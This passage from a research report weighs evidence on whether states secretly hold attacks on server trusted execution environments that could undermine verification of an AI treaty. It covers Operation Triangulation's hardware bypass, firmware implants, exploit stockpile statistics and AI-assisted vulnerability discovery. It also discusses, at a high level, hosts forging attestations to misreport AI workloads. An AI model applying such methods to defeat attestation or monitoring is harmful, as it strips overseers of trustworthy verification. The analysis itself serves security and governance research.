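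Most trackers were in the packaging, but in one 2024 case, a shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips had small trackers inside the servers. Reuters could not establish how often the authorities used trackers or who installed them. The method dates back to at least 1985, when US customs officers intercepted a crate of export-controlled equipment from Hughes Aircraft at an airport in Houston and put a tracker in it.

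The trackers were used for law enforcement. A tracker reports a server's location and does nothing to its processor, so this is not an attack on a TEE. People involved in the smuggling told Reuters they knew about the devices, and another source said they had seen images and videos of resellers removing trackers from Dell and Super Micro servers. But the report shows that someone with access to the supply chain can add hardware to an AI server before it reaches the buyer.

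Trackers in servers also complicate inspections. Two resellers based in China told Reuters that they regularly searched diverted servers for trackers. The month before, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over fears that its chips contained backdoors, which the company denied. A state that buys American AI servers therefore has a legitimate reason to open and search them. If inspectors later found broken factory seals or signs of handling, they could not assume that the host had installed an interposer. A treaty would need to let hosts check their machines first, perhaps in front of inspectors, and seal them afterwards.

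### Why no document shows a state breaking a server TEE

None of these documents shows a state breaking a server TEE. The Snowden files, the most detailed of them, could hardly have done so because they end in 2013, two years before SGX went on sale. AMD's first memory encryption for virtual machines came even later. Evidence from after 2013 concerns companies, allegations and shipments, and does not show the work inside an intelligence agency's chip laboratory.

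The record also leans heavily towards the United States because one American contractor copied a large archive. A similar leak from Beijing, Moscow or Tel Aviv might make the US programmes look ordinary. Even the Snowden files vary in how much they reveal. Budget requests and conference abstracts were written for readers who lacked the full details, and journalists then removed some of the most specific passages.

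The lack of a document is therefore weak evidence against claim B. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone starts with even odds that a given state has secretly broken a current TEE, and thinks there is a 10% chance that such a success would have become public by now. After finding no leak, the probability should fall to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47%.

The history of these programmes doesn't support a chance of exposure as high as 50%, which would change the result further, to 33%. The Jamboree ran for years before Snowden revealed it, and the CIA owned Crypto AG for almost half a century.

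## State hardware exploits found in the field

Unlike most leaked documents, an exploit recovered from a victim's device shows that an attack worked, and often what its developers knew about the hardware. It rarely shows who they were. Recovered exploits also come only from operations that somebody caught, and the most careful operations are the least likely to leave evidence, so states probably have better attacks than the ones investigators have recovered.

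No public report appears to describe a state caught attacking a server TEE. The closest case involves iPhones.

### Operation Triangulation

In early 2023 the Russian security company Kaspersky noticed odd traffic from its employees' iPhones on the Wi-Fi network at its Moscow headquarters. Kaspersky (2023) announced the attack that June and named it Operation Triangulation. The oldest traces dated from 2019, and the attack was still going on.

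The attack began with an iMessage that the victim never saw. Its attachment exploited a flaw in the way iPhones handle fonts, and further exploits gave the attackers access to the phone's entire memory. The chain used four zero-days, flaws unknown to the vendor. On recent iPhones, access to memory was not enough, because Apple's Page Protection Layer uses hardware to guard the page tables even from an attacker who controls the core of the operating system. TEEs work on a similar principle. AMD's table of page owners and the encrypted page tables in Intel's TDX also protect memory from the most powerful ordinary software on the machine.

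Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023), researchers at Kaspersky, explain how the attackers got past this protection. Apple's chips contain hardware registers, locations through which software controls a device, that Apple's firmware does not seem to use. The attackers wrote data, a destination address and a check value to these registers, and the chip then wrote the data directly to memory without applying the protection.

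The attackers may not have been able to do this from the start. The recovered exploit supports five generations of Apple chips, up to the A16 from 2022, so at least that version is newer than the traces from 2019.

#### What the attackers knew about the chip

Larin found no mention of the registers in Apple's hardware descriptions, published source code or firmware. He traced them to the graphics coprocessor partly because their addresses were close to ones Apple does list. When he monitored a Mac whose chip has the same feature, macOS never used it.

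The check value was another obstacle, with 20 bits in two halves of 10, each covering 256 bits of data. Larin's team first took it for a secret hash, but the hardware hacker Hector Martin recognised it as an error-correcting code. The team then concluded that the registers give direct access to the chip's cache, probably for debugging.

An error-correcting code of this kind is easier to work out than a secret hash. Each data bit has a fixed 10-bit entry in a table, and the check value combines the entries of all the bits that are 1. If the hardware revealed whether a guess was right, an attacker could fill in the table with at most

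256 × 1,024 = 262,144

guesses, few enough to automate. But the attacker would first have to know that the feature existed, which registers controlled it and in what order to use them. Larin and colleagues could not tell whether the attackers had worked all this out by experiment or found it in something Apple had released by mistake.

How the attackers learned of the hardware features matters for treaties. If they relied on experiment, any state with patient chip engineers might find similar features in server processors, much as Positive Technologies did with Intel's debugging circuits. If they had inside information, the attack is better evidence of access to a vendor than of laboratory skill.

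Apple fixed the flaw in software by adding the registers to a list of addresses that the operating system restricts. Vendors may be able to block hidden features in server chips the same way, but they cannot block attacks on the memory bus this way.

#### How Kaspersky caught it

Kaspersky needed months to recover the attack even though it had the infected phones. Forensic tools could not copy the storage of recent iPhones. The malware ran only in memory, so a restart erased it, and it deleted the message that had delivered it. The only traces in backups were records of data use by BackupAgent, a program that Apple had retired years earlier.

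Kaspersky says the investigators met in person, sometimes with their phones in shielded bags, in case the attackers were listening. They then waited for the attackers to reinfect the phones. To capture the attachment, they corrupted a few bytes of it in transit, so the download failed before the exploit could run and erase the evidence.

The attackers chose victims who worked for a security company and whose phones used a network the company monitored. Few other targets would have noticed the traffic, and even fewer could have traced it to a hardware flaw.

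### Who built it, and what else they had

On 1 June 2023 Russia's FSB accused US intelligence of hacking thousands of iPhones. According to Axios' *Russia accuses U.S. of hacking thousands of iPhones* (2023), the FSB said the victims included foreign diplomats and that Apple had cooperated closely with the NSA. Apple denied ever building a backdoor for any government, and the NSA declined to comment. The Record's *Russia accuses US of hacking thousands of Apple devices to spy on diplomats* (2023) quotes the security analyst Oleg Shakirov as saying that such FSB accusations are somewhat specific but lack technical detail.

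In March 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) described a kit of 23 iPhone exploits, including one for the hardware flaw used in Triangulation. Details of the flaw had been public for two years, so its presence in the kit proved little by itself. But a code comparison in Kaspersky's *Coruna* (2026) showed that the kit contained an updated version of the Triangulation exploit, built on the same framework as the kit's other exploits.

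iVerify's *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) concludes that a state built the kit, "very likely the United States", and that somebody then leaked or stole it. iVerify's co-founder Rocky Cole told CyberScoop, in *Possible U.S.-developed exploits linked to first known 'mass' iOS attack* (2026), that comments in the code resembled the insider jokes of American programmers. This is suggestive, but several countries have agencies full of native English speakers, and an author can fake comments. iVerify also sells protection against such attacks. Google did not name a builder. The case for an American origin is stronger than it was in 2023, but Triangulation remains unattributed.

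Besides the attack on the Page Protection Layer that Kaspersky exposed in 2023, Coruna includes four other ways past that layer. Apple closed the exposed one in iOS 16.6. Google Threat Intelligence Group lists another that worked until iOS 17.0, and two more that worked on iOS 17. Kaspersky found that the developers wrote two of the kit's kernel exploits after the discovery of Triangulation, and inferred from the code that they were still working on the kit around December 2023.

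A few months after Apple's repair, the exploit's developers could apparently defeat the same protection on current iPhones by other means. In the terms used for TEEs, the repair had removed the target from *P*, the set that published attacks can break. If the developers worked for a state, the target was still in *S*, the set that the state can break. Although this case concerns phones rather than TEEs, it is the best field evidence that fixing published attacks may not protect a product from the people who found them.

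The rest of the kit became public only because it spread. Google captured parts of it in February 2025 from a customer of a surveillance company, and in the summer found a suspected Russian espionage group using it against Ukrainians. Google recovered the complete kit late that year, after criminals operating from China had put it on many fake financial websites. One of the criminals had carelessly deployed a debugging version that contained the exploits' internal names. iVerify estimated that the criminals' campaign had affected at least 42,000 devices.

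Versions are still circulating. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) tied more than 480 advertising domains to a campaign that was delivering exploit kits from the Coruna family and a second family as recently as November 2026. A treaty host would have no reason to spread its attack this way. It could confine the attack to servers in its own buildings, where no outside victim would receive a copy.

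### Hard-drive firmware and tampered goods

An older case is easier to attribute. Kaspersky's *Equation Group* (2015) describes a hacking group active since at least 2001, with more than 500 known victims. Its tools included two modules that rewrote hard drive firmware. The altered firmware remained after the drive was reformatted and the operating system reinstalled, and it could hide stolen data in an area of the disk not visible to the computer.

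The first module, apparently compiled in 2010, worked on six categories of drive. By 2013 the group had a second that worked on 12, from makers including Seagate, Western Digital, Samsung and Toshiba. Both modules used many undocumented commands that differed from maker to maker. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Did the NSA embed spyware in your computer?*, Kaspersky's Costin Raiu argued that building them was impossible without the makers' private source code. That may be too strong, since outsiders have reverse-engineered other undocumented hardware. But repeating the work for so many products would have taken a large and patient team.

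The forensic evidence and the documents support each other here. The NSA's ANT catalogue lists a hard-drive firmware implant called IRATEMONK. The Moscow Times reported that a former NSA employee confirmed Kaspersky's analysis, and that another former intelligence operative confirmed the agency knew how to hide spyware in hard drives. Kaspersky did not name a country. The Chinese security company Antiy also examined the group's tools in *A Trojan That Modifies Hard Drive Firmware* (2015).

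Kaspersky identified only a few victims of the firmware modules and concluded that the group saved the modules for its most valuable targets. The low count may also reflect how hard such firmware is to find. Kaspersky (2015) points out that any check of a drive's firmware relies on the firmware itself, so an altered drive can pass. Kaspersky had also found only four major versions of another of the group's tools, although the latest was number 13. Some of the missing versions may never have left the laboratory, but Kaspersky thought it was probably seeing only a small part of the group's activity.

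The same group tampered with physical goods. After a scientific conference in Houston in 2009, some participants received by post a CD of the proceedings that also carried the group's spyware and two zero-day exploits. Kaspersky did not believe the organisers had done this on purpose, and could not establish how or where the group had gained access to the discs.

A far larger case of tampering with electronics became public in September 2024, when thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded. Israeli intelligence had hidden explosives in the batteries before the pagers reached their buyers, and Israel's prime minister later acknowledged approving the operation. The pagers had worked normally until the attack. The operation shows that a state can control a supply chain and hide components from a customer with good reason to distrust its suppliers,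 but not that it can defeat a chip's security protections.

### The Supermicro dispute

The best-known allegation of hardware tampering in servers has much weaker evidence behind it. In *The Big Hack*, published in October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to motherboards made for Supermicro, an American server company. The altered boards had allegedly reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Bloomberg cited 17 unnamed sources.

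Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's story in unusual detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials. A firm hired by Supermicro tested a sample of boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer version of the allegation in 2021, but it did not produce an altered board with either article.

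The companies had a commercial interest in denying the story, and an intelligence agency might have asked witnesses to keep quiet. But a spy chip is a physical object, and after October 2018 many engineers had both Supermicro boards and a strong motive to examine them. No specimen has been made public. Someone who began with even odds that the story was true, and thought a true story had an 80% chance of producing a public specimen by now, would lower the probability to about 17%. The allegation could still be partly right, but it is too weak to count as evidence of what China can do to a server.

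### Why nobody has caught an attack on a TEE

The same reasoning gives a very different result for TEEs, because attacks on them are much harder to notice. Let *q* be the chance that the public would have learned by now of a state's use of a secret attack on current TEEs, if the state held one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the state has used the attack on somebody else's machine, a 20% chance that the victim then investigated and a 20% chance that the investigators recognised the attack. Then *q* is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2%, and the lack of any known case lowers the probability that the state holds such an attack only from 50% to 49.5%. These inputs are guesses, but *q* would have to be many times larger for the lack of known cases to matter much.

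*q* is probably small. Victims detected Triangulation because it sent data over a network they controlled. A host that forges an attestation need not contact any outside server, and the forgery carries a valid signature. An interposer leaves no log entry after it is removed. A cloud customer who suspects an attack usually can't open the server, and memory encryption obstructs investigators as Apple's restrictions obstructed Kaspersky.

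The silence is better evidence against frequent use. If states had carried out 50 separate attacks on TEEs, each with a 4% chance of exposure (0.2 × 0.2), the chance that at least one would have come to light is

1 − 0.96^50 ≈ 87%.

That calculation treats the 50 attacks as independent. If they all exploited the same blind spot, the true figure would be lower. Still, it is reasonable to infer that states do not routinely break other people's TEEs. That inference does not cover a host that attacks its own servers, because no victim is in a position to investigate.

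States may also have had no need to attack TEEs. A government that wants data from a cloud server can often serve the provider with a legal order, steal an employee's password or hack the customer's laptop, where the data is not in a TEE. Even very capable groups use easier methods when they can. The Equation Group, for example, captured an exploit that other hackers had used and then used it against government users in Afghanistan.

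This explanation accounts for the lack of public reports at least as well as secret success does, and it weakens claim B, that a state holds at least one unpublished attack on current TEEs. An agency with easier routes may never have developed such an attack, or it may have developed one and kept it in reserve, and the field evidence does not show which.

Under a treaty, a state that decided to cheat could have a reason to attack a TEE even if it had never had one before. A host that wants to misreport its own AI workloads already has the data, so legal orders and stolen passwords would not help it.

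## Statistics on zero-day stockpiles and rediscovery

An attack that an agency keeps in reserve leaves no traces on anyone's machine, so field investigations cannot count such attacks. Researchers can estimate their number only roughly, using statistics from ordinary software. A government's stockpile is the set of zero-days it holds at one time without telling the vendor. Its size depends on how often the government acquires a zero-day, which governments publish almost nothing about, and how long each one stays secret, which researchers have measured.

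### How long exploits stay secret

The most detailed data come from a group of researchers who built exploits for government customers. Ablon and Bogart (2017) analysed 207 of the group's exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. Another 20 to 30 were too sensitive to include. Ablon and Bogart call the group BUSBY to protect its identity. Because some of its members had worked for nation-states, they treat the collection as a stand-in for a sophisticated state's arsenal. Its size is also plausible for such an arsenal, since some experts believe the US government holds about 200 zero-days, according to Benton's *Malware Attacks Used by US Government Retain Potency for Many Years*.

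The lifetime estimate uses 127 exploits that had a known discovery date and were either still secret or had become public because somebody else disclosed the flaw. About half were still secret when the study ended. Averaging only the others would make exploits look shorter-lived than they are, because the most durable ones would be missing. Ablon and Bogart therefore fitted a model in which a secret has the same chance of exposure every year, however old it is. Under that assumption,

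mean life = total time observed / number of exposures.

Exploits stayed secret for an estimated average of 6.9 years. This corresponds to 63 exposures over about 435 years of secrecy, added up across all 127 exploits. The 95% confidence interval for the average is 5.39 to 8.84 years, but individual exploits varied far more. A quarter were public within 1.51 years, half within 5.07 and three-quarters within 9.53. A constant rate of exposure would put these points at 1.98, 4.78 and 9.57 years, so it fits the data well, except that more exploits than expected became public early.

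Ablon and Bogart looked for features that might predict a long life, such as the operating system or whether the source code was public. They found none that were statistically significant, though the sample was small. BUSBY had bought nine exploits from outsiders. The seven that became public lasted 1.4 years on average, which suggests that purchased exploits become public sooner. The average is probably a little low because it excludes the two that nobody disclosed.

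Developers often remove a flaw unknowingly when they rewrite code. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits stopped working this way, but the 6.9-year estimate also excludes the 21 exploits classed as lost to such rewrites. The useful life of a software exploit is therefore shorter than the time it stays secret. A flaw in silicon could remain useful for longer, since nobody rewrites the memory encryption of a server that has already shipped.

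### Why two studies found different rediscovery rates

Rediscovery, the independent discovery of the same vulnerability by a second party, is one of the main ways a government loses a secret. Ablon and Bogart found that in a typical year outsiders discovered and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws in BUSBY's stock. Over 90 days the figure was 0.87%, and over the whole 14 years it was about 40%.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) reached a higher figure by a different method. It collected 2,679 records of mostly serious vulnerabilities in four open-source products and counted how many at least two separate parties had reported.

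| Software | Vulnerabilities | Found more than once | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These figures come from the revised version of October 2017. The July version counted some automatically generated duplicates in Chrome's records as independent finds, and its rates for Chrome and Firefox were about three percentage points higher. There, Herr and colleagues also suggested that rediscovery of flaws known to the US government might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use. They removed that estimate from the revision, explaining that nobody outside government knows how the vulnerabilities it holds differ from others.

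Much of the gap between the two studies exists because they counted different kinds of flaws. Herr and colleagues studied flaws that people had reported to vendors, including many that were easy to find. They quote figures from the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd in which researchers rediscovered 16.9% of the most severe flaws but 28.1% of those one level down, so the mix of flaws in a sample can change its rediscovery rate substantially. BUSBY chose flaws that would be useful in operations, and about 60% of its exploits were for closed-source products.

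The studies also counted different events. Herr and colleagues counted rediscovery by any two finders, but could observe it only until a patch came out, because people have little reason to report a flaw after that. They think this makes their rates too low. Ablon and Bogart counted private discoveries that later became public. Neither dataset would include a flaw that two intelligence services found and kept secret, although this kind of overlap matters most for comparing states.

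The gap is also smaller than the headline figures suggest. If the average secret lasts 6.9 years and the rate of exposure is constant, the share exposed in one year is

1 − exp(−1/6.9) ≈ 13.5%,

which is more than double RAND's own figure of 5.76% and close to the 12.7% that Herr and colleagues found. The lower figure has a larger denominator, because it includes exploits for abandoned products and exploits whose status was uncertain. It is also the median across years, so a few bad years have little effect on it. The closeness of 13.5% to 12.7% is partly luck, since the two rates measure different things. Still, anyone who quotes 6.9 years and 5.76% together should know that the second does not follow from the first.

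No later study seems to have examined a private stock of exploits in as much detail. The best available numbers are therefore nearly ten years old and predate AI tools for finding flaws.

### Enclaves are almost absent from the data

RAND's list of exploits has no category for attacks on TEEs. The nearest entries are one hardware exploit that requires physical access and six exploits that escape from a hypervisor or a sandbox, a barrier that confines a program. The lack of a TEE category is very weak evidence that BUSBY's customers had no TEE attacks, because the data stop in March 2016, months after Intel began selling processors with SGX, and the list omits the most sensitive exploits.

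Herr and colleagues mention one TEE flaw, in the secure environment on Qualcomm's phone chips. The researcher Gal Beniamini found it in 2015, and so did Qualcomm's own staff. The case shows that an outside researcher and a chip's maker can find the same TEE flaw independently. Herr and colleagues chose it as an example of a duplicate that outsiders could verify, so it isn't evidence of how often people rediscover TEE flaws.

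### How governments acquire flaws and decide which to keep

In the United States, officials from several agencies decide whether to keep a vulnerability secret or tell the vendor through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities this way in fiscal year 2023. Officials had decided in earlier years to keep ten of them secret. The intelligence agencies do not record how many of these vulnerabilities vendors later fixed.

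The appendix doesn't give the number of vulnerabilities kept or the types of product affected, so it can't show whether TEE flaws were among them. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains that the classified version must also cover flaws that agencies withheld from review, as loopholes in the process allow. The law required similar appendices going back to 2018, but the one for 2023 was the first to appear.

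The NSA said in 2015 that it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the vulnerabilities that went through its internal review. If the government's 39 disclosures in 2023 were 91% of the vulnerabilities it considered, it considered about 43 and kept four. If each lasted 6.9 years, keeping four a year would build up a stock of about 28. This rough estimate applies one agency's earlier disclosure rate to a wider process in 2023, and it omits vulnerabilities that did not go through review, so the real number could be much higher.

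The usual argument for disclosure is that it lets the vendor protect everyone else, which justifies giving up an intelligence tool. That argument is also weaker for physical attacks on TEEs. If the vendor regards interposers as out of scope and cannot repair the silicon, disclosure would warn users but would not produce a patch. An agency that found such an attack could therefore make a better case than usual for keeping it secret.

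Chinese rules give the government early access to vulnerabilities that others discover. Since September 2021, providers of network products have had to report vulnerabilities to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of them. The rules also forbid people to share undisclosed vulnerabilities with foreign organisations other than the vendor. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud, whose staff had told the developers of Log4j, a widely used program, about a severe flaw in it without promptly telling the ministry. Researchers writing for the Atlantic Council found in 2023 that the ministry passes reports to bodies that include a branch of China's main civilian intelligence service.

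University attacks on TEEs often stay under embargo for about half a year. A government that received the details within 48 hours would have them for nearly all of that time. China's vulnerability-reporting rules have no provisions specific to TEEs. It is unclear whether they require American chipmakers to report a flaw that their headquarters learns about, or whether they count a physical attack as a vulnerability when the vendor calls it out of scope.

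#### What exploits cost to buy

A state that finds no vulnerabilities itself can buy exploits. In 2016, the exploit broker Zerodium offered up to $1.5 million for a way to take over an iPhone remotely. One research firm told Ablon and Bogart that it charged three to five times Zerodium's list prices, which would mean up to $7.5 million for that exploit if the multiple held for the most expensive items. By 2023, a Russian broker, Operation Zero, was advertising up to $20 million for a full set of phone exploits.

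Ablon and Bogart attribute most of an exploit's price to scarcity and demand, and only a small part to labour. Prices are therefore a better measure of how many buyers want an attack than of how hard it is to find. Few buyers want an attack that works only for whoever already controls the server. Brokers' advertisements concentrate on phones, browsers and other products that hold the secrets of spies' usual targets. A TEE attack might have a low market price, or none, and still be extremely useful to a state that wants to cheat on a treaty.

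#### Leaks and thefts

The NSA reportedly used EternalBlue, an exploit that attacks file sharing in Windows, for more than five years. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, and a group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploit the following month. The WannaCry ransomware used it to spread around the world in May, and the NotPetya malware followed in June. *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) cites both attacks as reminders that criminals can exploit the flaws that governments keep for intelligence work.

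Herr and colleagues note that only one of five serious flaws in the leak had already turned up in use elsewhere and been patched. They warn against reading much into this 20% rediscovery rate, because nobody knows what share of the NSA's stock the leak contained.

Theft can also move an exploit from one state to another without exposing it. In October 2025 Peter Williams, a former general manager of Trenchant, pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets. Trenchant, which belongs to the American defence contractor L3Harris, develops exploits for the US government and its allies. Over about three years, Williams sold at least eight exploit components to a Russian broker for about $1.3 million, or roughly $160,000 each. Prosecutors put the company's loss at $35 million. The published court documents do not describe any of the components as a TEE attack.

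After a theft like this, Trenchant's customers keep the same number of exploits until somebody notices, and the buyer gains up to eight more without doing any research. States acquire exploits through purchases, thefts and compulsory reports as well as their own discoveries, so an estimate of a state's acquisition rate based only on the skill of its laboratories would be too low.

### A simple model of the secret stock

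Suppose that a state acquires *r* new TEE attacks a year and that each stays secret for *L* years on average. Once the process has settled down, the expected stock is

*rL*.

The reasoning is the same as for a shop. If ten customers enter every hour and each stays for half an hour, the shop contains five customers on average. If attacks also arrive at random, independently of one another (a Poisson process), the chance of having none at a given moment is exp(−*rL*). The chance of having at least one is then

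1 − exp(−*rL*).

This result holds for any distribution of lifetimes with the same average, provided that the lifetimes are independent, so the rate of exposure need not be constant.

In the model, the stock takes time to level off, but the TEEs on current servers are only a few years old. If secrets have a constant rate of exposure and the state began work *T* years ago with no attacks, the expected stock is *rL*(1 − exp(−*T*/*L*)). The last column of the table gives the chance that the state holds at least one attack after three years.

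| Attacks acquired per year (*r*) | Years each stays secret (*L*) | Long-run stock (*rL*) | Chance of at least one | Chance after three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 3.45 | 97% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 53% | 48% |
| 0.2 | 6.9 | 1.38 | 75% | 39% |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.30 | 26% | 23% |

The values of *r* are assumptions, because no public source gives a state's rate of discovery for TEEs. The values of *L* come from data on software exploits. The longer is RAND's average, and the shorter is about the age by which a quarter of BUSBY's exploits had become public. Depending on which values are used, claim B, that a state holds at least one unpublished attack on current TEEs, could be nearly certain or fairly unlikely.

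An *r* of 0.5 means one new attack every two years, which is modest compared with the pace of public research. Academics published seven attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP in about a year, some of them from very small teams. An agency with ten good people on the problem and the right equipment should be able to manage one every two years. But the agency has to assign those people, and none of the leaked documents or recovered exploits shows that any agency has done so for server TEEs. If there is a 50% chance that a given state has never tried, every percentage in the table is halved, so 97% becomes about 48%. That makes as much difference as the choice between the two lifetimes.

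TEEs also provide some evidence about *L*. Intel's third-generation Xeon processors, which introduced the weaker server version of SGX, went on sale in April 2021, and WireTap and Battering RAM appeared in the autumn of 2025. A state that had noticed the weakness at launch could have kept it secret for almost four and a half years. The first Intel servers with DDR5 memory went on sale in January 2023, and TEE.fail became public in October 2025, so a secret attack on those servers would have lasted less than three years. These are maximum lifetimes for attacks that became public. The sample leaves out any attack that is still secret, the same problem that kept RAND from simply averaging the lifetimes of its dead exploits.

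The model probably overstates the state's chances because it assumes that attacks are independent. One repair can remove several attacks if they share a weakness, as BREAKFAST and Fabricked do. Suppose the state finds and loses attacks in families of three. The average stock is still 3.45 attacks, but that is only 1.15 families, and the chance of having at least one attack falls from 97% to 68%. The stock is also spread across products. If the attacks the state finds divide evenly between Intel and AMD, its long-run chance of having one that works on a given vendor's product is about 82%, even in the most favourable row of the table. Exploits for other targets, such as phones, would not raise that chance.

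In another respect, the model understates what the state can do, because it removes an attack from the stockpile once the attack is published, even though the attack still works on servers that vendors can't fix.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody has published

Separate teams published WireTap and Battering RAM on the same day. Both attacks used interposers on DDR4 memory and relied on the processor's encryption being deterministic. One way to estimate how many similar weaknesses remain is capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch and count the marked fish. If a tenth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the fish in the lake.

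The same reasoning applies to flaws. If one team finds *n*₁ flaws, another finds *n*₂, and *m* of them are the same, the estimated total is

*N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂/*m*.

If two teams each find four flaws and one flaw is common to both, the estimated total is 4 × 4 / 1 = 16. The teams have found seven different flaws, so about nine remain hidden.

The method assumes that the teams search independently, but researchers read the same papers, attend the same conferences and follow one another's hints. One exploit developer who spoke to Ablon and Bogart compared the field to children's football, in which one player runs towards the ball and everyone else follows. If shared ideas raise the overlap in the example from one flaw to two, the estimated total falls from 16 to 8. The teams would then have found six different flaws between them, so the estimate of those still hidden would fall from nine to two,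 even though the actual total had not changed.

Differences in difficulty have a similar effect. Both teams tend to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones, which increases the overlap and makes the total look small. Specialisation has the opposite effect. A team that studies memory buses and one that studies AMD's firmware may never find the same flaw, even if few flaws exist.

For WireTap and Battering RAM, even *m* is open to dispute. It is one if the flaw is deterministic encryption, which both teams found, but zero if each attack counts as a separate flaw because one records memory traffic and the other redirects it. When *m* is zero, the formula gives no finite answer. Ablon and Bogart use the term "close collision" for different vulnerabilities in the same place in the code, and the two attacks fit that description fairly well. They usefully illustrate capture–recapture but are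 far too little data for an estimate.

The coincidence is more informative about states. If two university teams found the same weakness at about the same time, it was probably within reach of any competent group that looked, and a government laboratory with a better analyser could have found it earlier. Frequent collisions therefore make it more likely that states already know the weaknesses academics are finding. They also mean that academics will soon find the ones states know, which shortens *L*. A state with the same ideas as everyone else may collect many secrets but keep each for only a year or two. The secrets that last are more likely to come from unusual methods or inside information that public researchers lack.

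### What AI-assisted discovery changes

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. Two months later the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

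That distinction matters in the stock model. BUSBY's developers needed a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, less than 1% of the 6.9 years that the average exploit stayed secret. Even if AI eliminated those 22 days, a software stockpile would hardly grow unless the developers also had a backlog of flaws waiting for attention. Finding new flaws faster, however, would raise *r* directly.

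Attacks on TEEs may be different, because much of the work comes after the original idea, as it did for TEE.fail. An AI model that is good at exploitation could help with the software side of that work, such as getting the right data onto the monitored part of the bus, but it would not solder an interposer or notice that a probe had slipped. AI should therefore speed up attacks like Mior, which depend on understanding firmware and configuration registers, more than attacks that require months at a laboratory bench. However, there is little evidence specific to hardware, and Epoch AI's review was about software.

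AI can also shorten *L*, because vendors and academics can use the same tools. If a state's discovery rate *r* doubles and *L* halves, the expected stock does not change. If *r* rises from 0.5 to 1 but *L* falls from 6.9 years to 1.5, the expected stock drops from 3.45 to 1.5, and the chance of holding at least one attack drops from 97% to 78%. Vendors have an advantage in finding flaws first because they have the source code and design documents, which AI models can search far more thoroughly than human reviewers can.

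Collisions should also become more common. Herr and colleagues observe that people who use the same automated testing tools tend to find the same flaws, and they count those finds as true rediscoveries. Researchers who give similar instructions to the same few AI models will probably find the same flaws even more often. That would make capture–recapture estimates less reliable, since a high overlap could mean that few flaws remain or that all the searchers miss the same ones. A state with its own models, trained on stolen designs or its own laboratory results, might find flaws that the public models miss and keep them for longer.

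Faster discovery will protect a treaty mainly against firmware flaws, because vendors cannot repair weak memory encryption on servers already in use.

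## Historical gaps between secret and public knowledge

The data on software exploits measure how long a single flaw stays secret. Historical cases show the lead time, the number of years between an agency's discovery of a technique and its discovery by open researchers. If agencies are usually ten years ahead, before the current TEEs existed they knew the methods that universities published in 2025 and 2026. The best-dated cases come from cryptography and from spying on electronic equipment.

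### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Ordinary encryption requires two people to share a secret key before they can communicate. Public-key cryptography removes that requirement, because the recipient can publish one key for encrypting messages and keep another for decrypting them. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman presented the idea in June 1976. James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had already proved it possible in an internal report of January 1970.

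Ellis, in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, describes what followed. In November 1973 Ellis's colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method. The recipient multiplies two secret primes and publishes the product *N*. The sender turns a message *M* into

*C* = *M*^*N* mod *N*,

and only someone who knows the primes can reverse the calculation. This is a special case of RSA, which its inventors published in April 1977. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, wrote up what is now called Diffie–Hellman key exchange in August 1976, three months before Diffie and Hellman published it. Ellis adds that Williamson had thought of it much earlier.

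GCHQ's lead was therefore more than six years for the idea, more than three for the first workable method and at least three months for the second. But Ellis concedes that GCHQ did not anticipate one major family of public-key systems, and Schneier writes in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the British never thought of digital signatures, on which every attestation now depends.

GCHQ revealed the work only in 1997, and the copies that circulated afterwards had been retyped. According to a discussion on Cryptography Stack Exchange, the security researcher Ross Anderson suspected alterations, perhaps to hide GCHQ's name. The dates are still about as reliable as dates for secret work can be. GCHQ later released scans of two early reports, which closely match the retyped versions, and a 1977 document that the NSA released supports the order of events.

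### Differential cryptanalysis and the design of DES

IBM developed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, with technical advice from the NSA. The US government adopted it in 1977 and published the algorithm but not the reasons for its design, so many people suspected a hidden weakness.

DES mixes a message with key bits using XOR (written ⊕), an operation that flips a message bit when the key bit is 1 and leaves it alone when the key bit is 0. If two messages *a* and *b* meet the same key *k*, then

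(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*.

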